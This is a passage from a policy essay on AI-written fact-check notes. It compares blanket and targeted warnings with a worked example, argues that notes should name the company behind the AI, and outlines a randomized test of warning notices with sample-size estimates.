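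A warning on every verdict reduces readers' belief in correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. Suppose a checker issues 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and readers believe 80% of both the correct and the wrong ones. A warning lowers that to 60% wherever it appears. Suppose also that 50 of the verdicts switch between "true" and "false" when the system swaps the poster's account. One of the two labels for each of those claims must be wrong, so we can assume that about half of the 50 published verdicts are wrong.

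| Where the warning appears | Wrong verdicts that readers stop believing | Right verdicts that readers stop believing |
|---|---|---|
| On all 1,000 | 20 | 180 |
| Only on the 50 that switch | 5 | 5 |

The general warning prevents nine correct beliefs for each mistaken one it prevents, while the targeted warning prevents only one. But the targeted warning misses most of the errors, since 75 of the 100 wrong verdicts don't switch. For the 50 verdicts that do switch, right and wrong, the human review described earlier would work better than a warning.

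Showing readers the model's input is worthwhile if it helps them find mistakes. The material that the release checklist offers to posters can help other readers do this too. A long list of links may only look authoritative, as source labels did in *When Should I Trust This?*.

AI-written notes should carry a label that names the company behind the AI. Judging by the reactions to Grok, a company name may divide readers more than the word "AI" does. But X's own accounts write most of the notes that X displays, and readers can't allow for a conflict of interest without knowing who wrote a note. If they trust a note only because they don't know who wrote it, that trust isn't warranted. The label can truthfully add that human raters who usually disagree approved the note, which may offset some of the loss of trust. In a study by Martel and colleagues that Glauser describes, people could find panels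 of ordinary users at least as trustworthy as experts if the panels were large, were balanced between the parties and had discussed the case.

A platform could test these choices before adopting them. It would randomly assign readers to see no notice, a general notice, or an audit result showing a disadvantage to either their own group or another one. Some of the verdicts would be wrong, and the platform would correct them afterwards. The main measure would be the gap between belief in right verdicts and belief in wrong ones, because a notice that lowers both equally only makes people more cynical. The test would need to be large. DiGiuseppe and Robison had about 536 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a loss of persuasion of about 21%. Detecting a 10% loss with a similar design would require roughly 2,300 people per group, and comparing the effects on right and wrong verdicts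 would require more.
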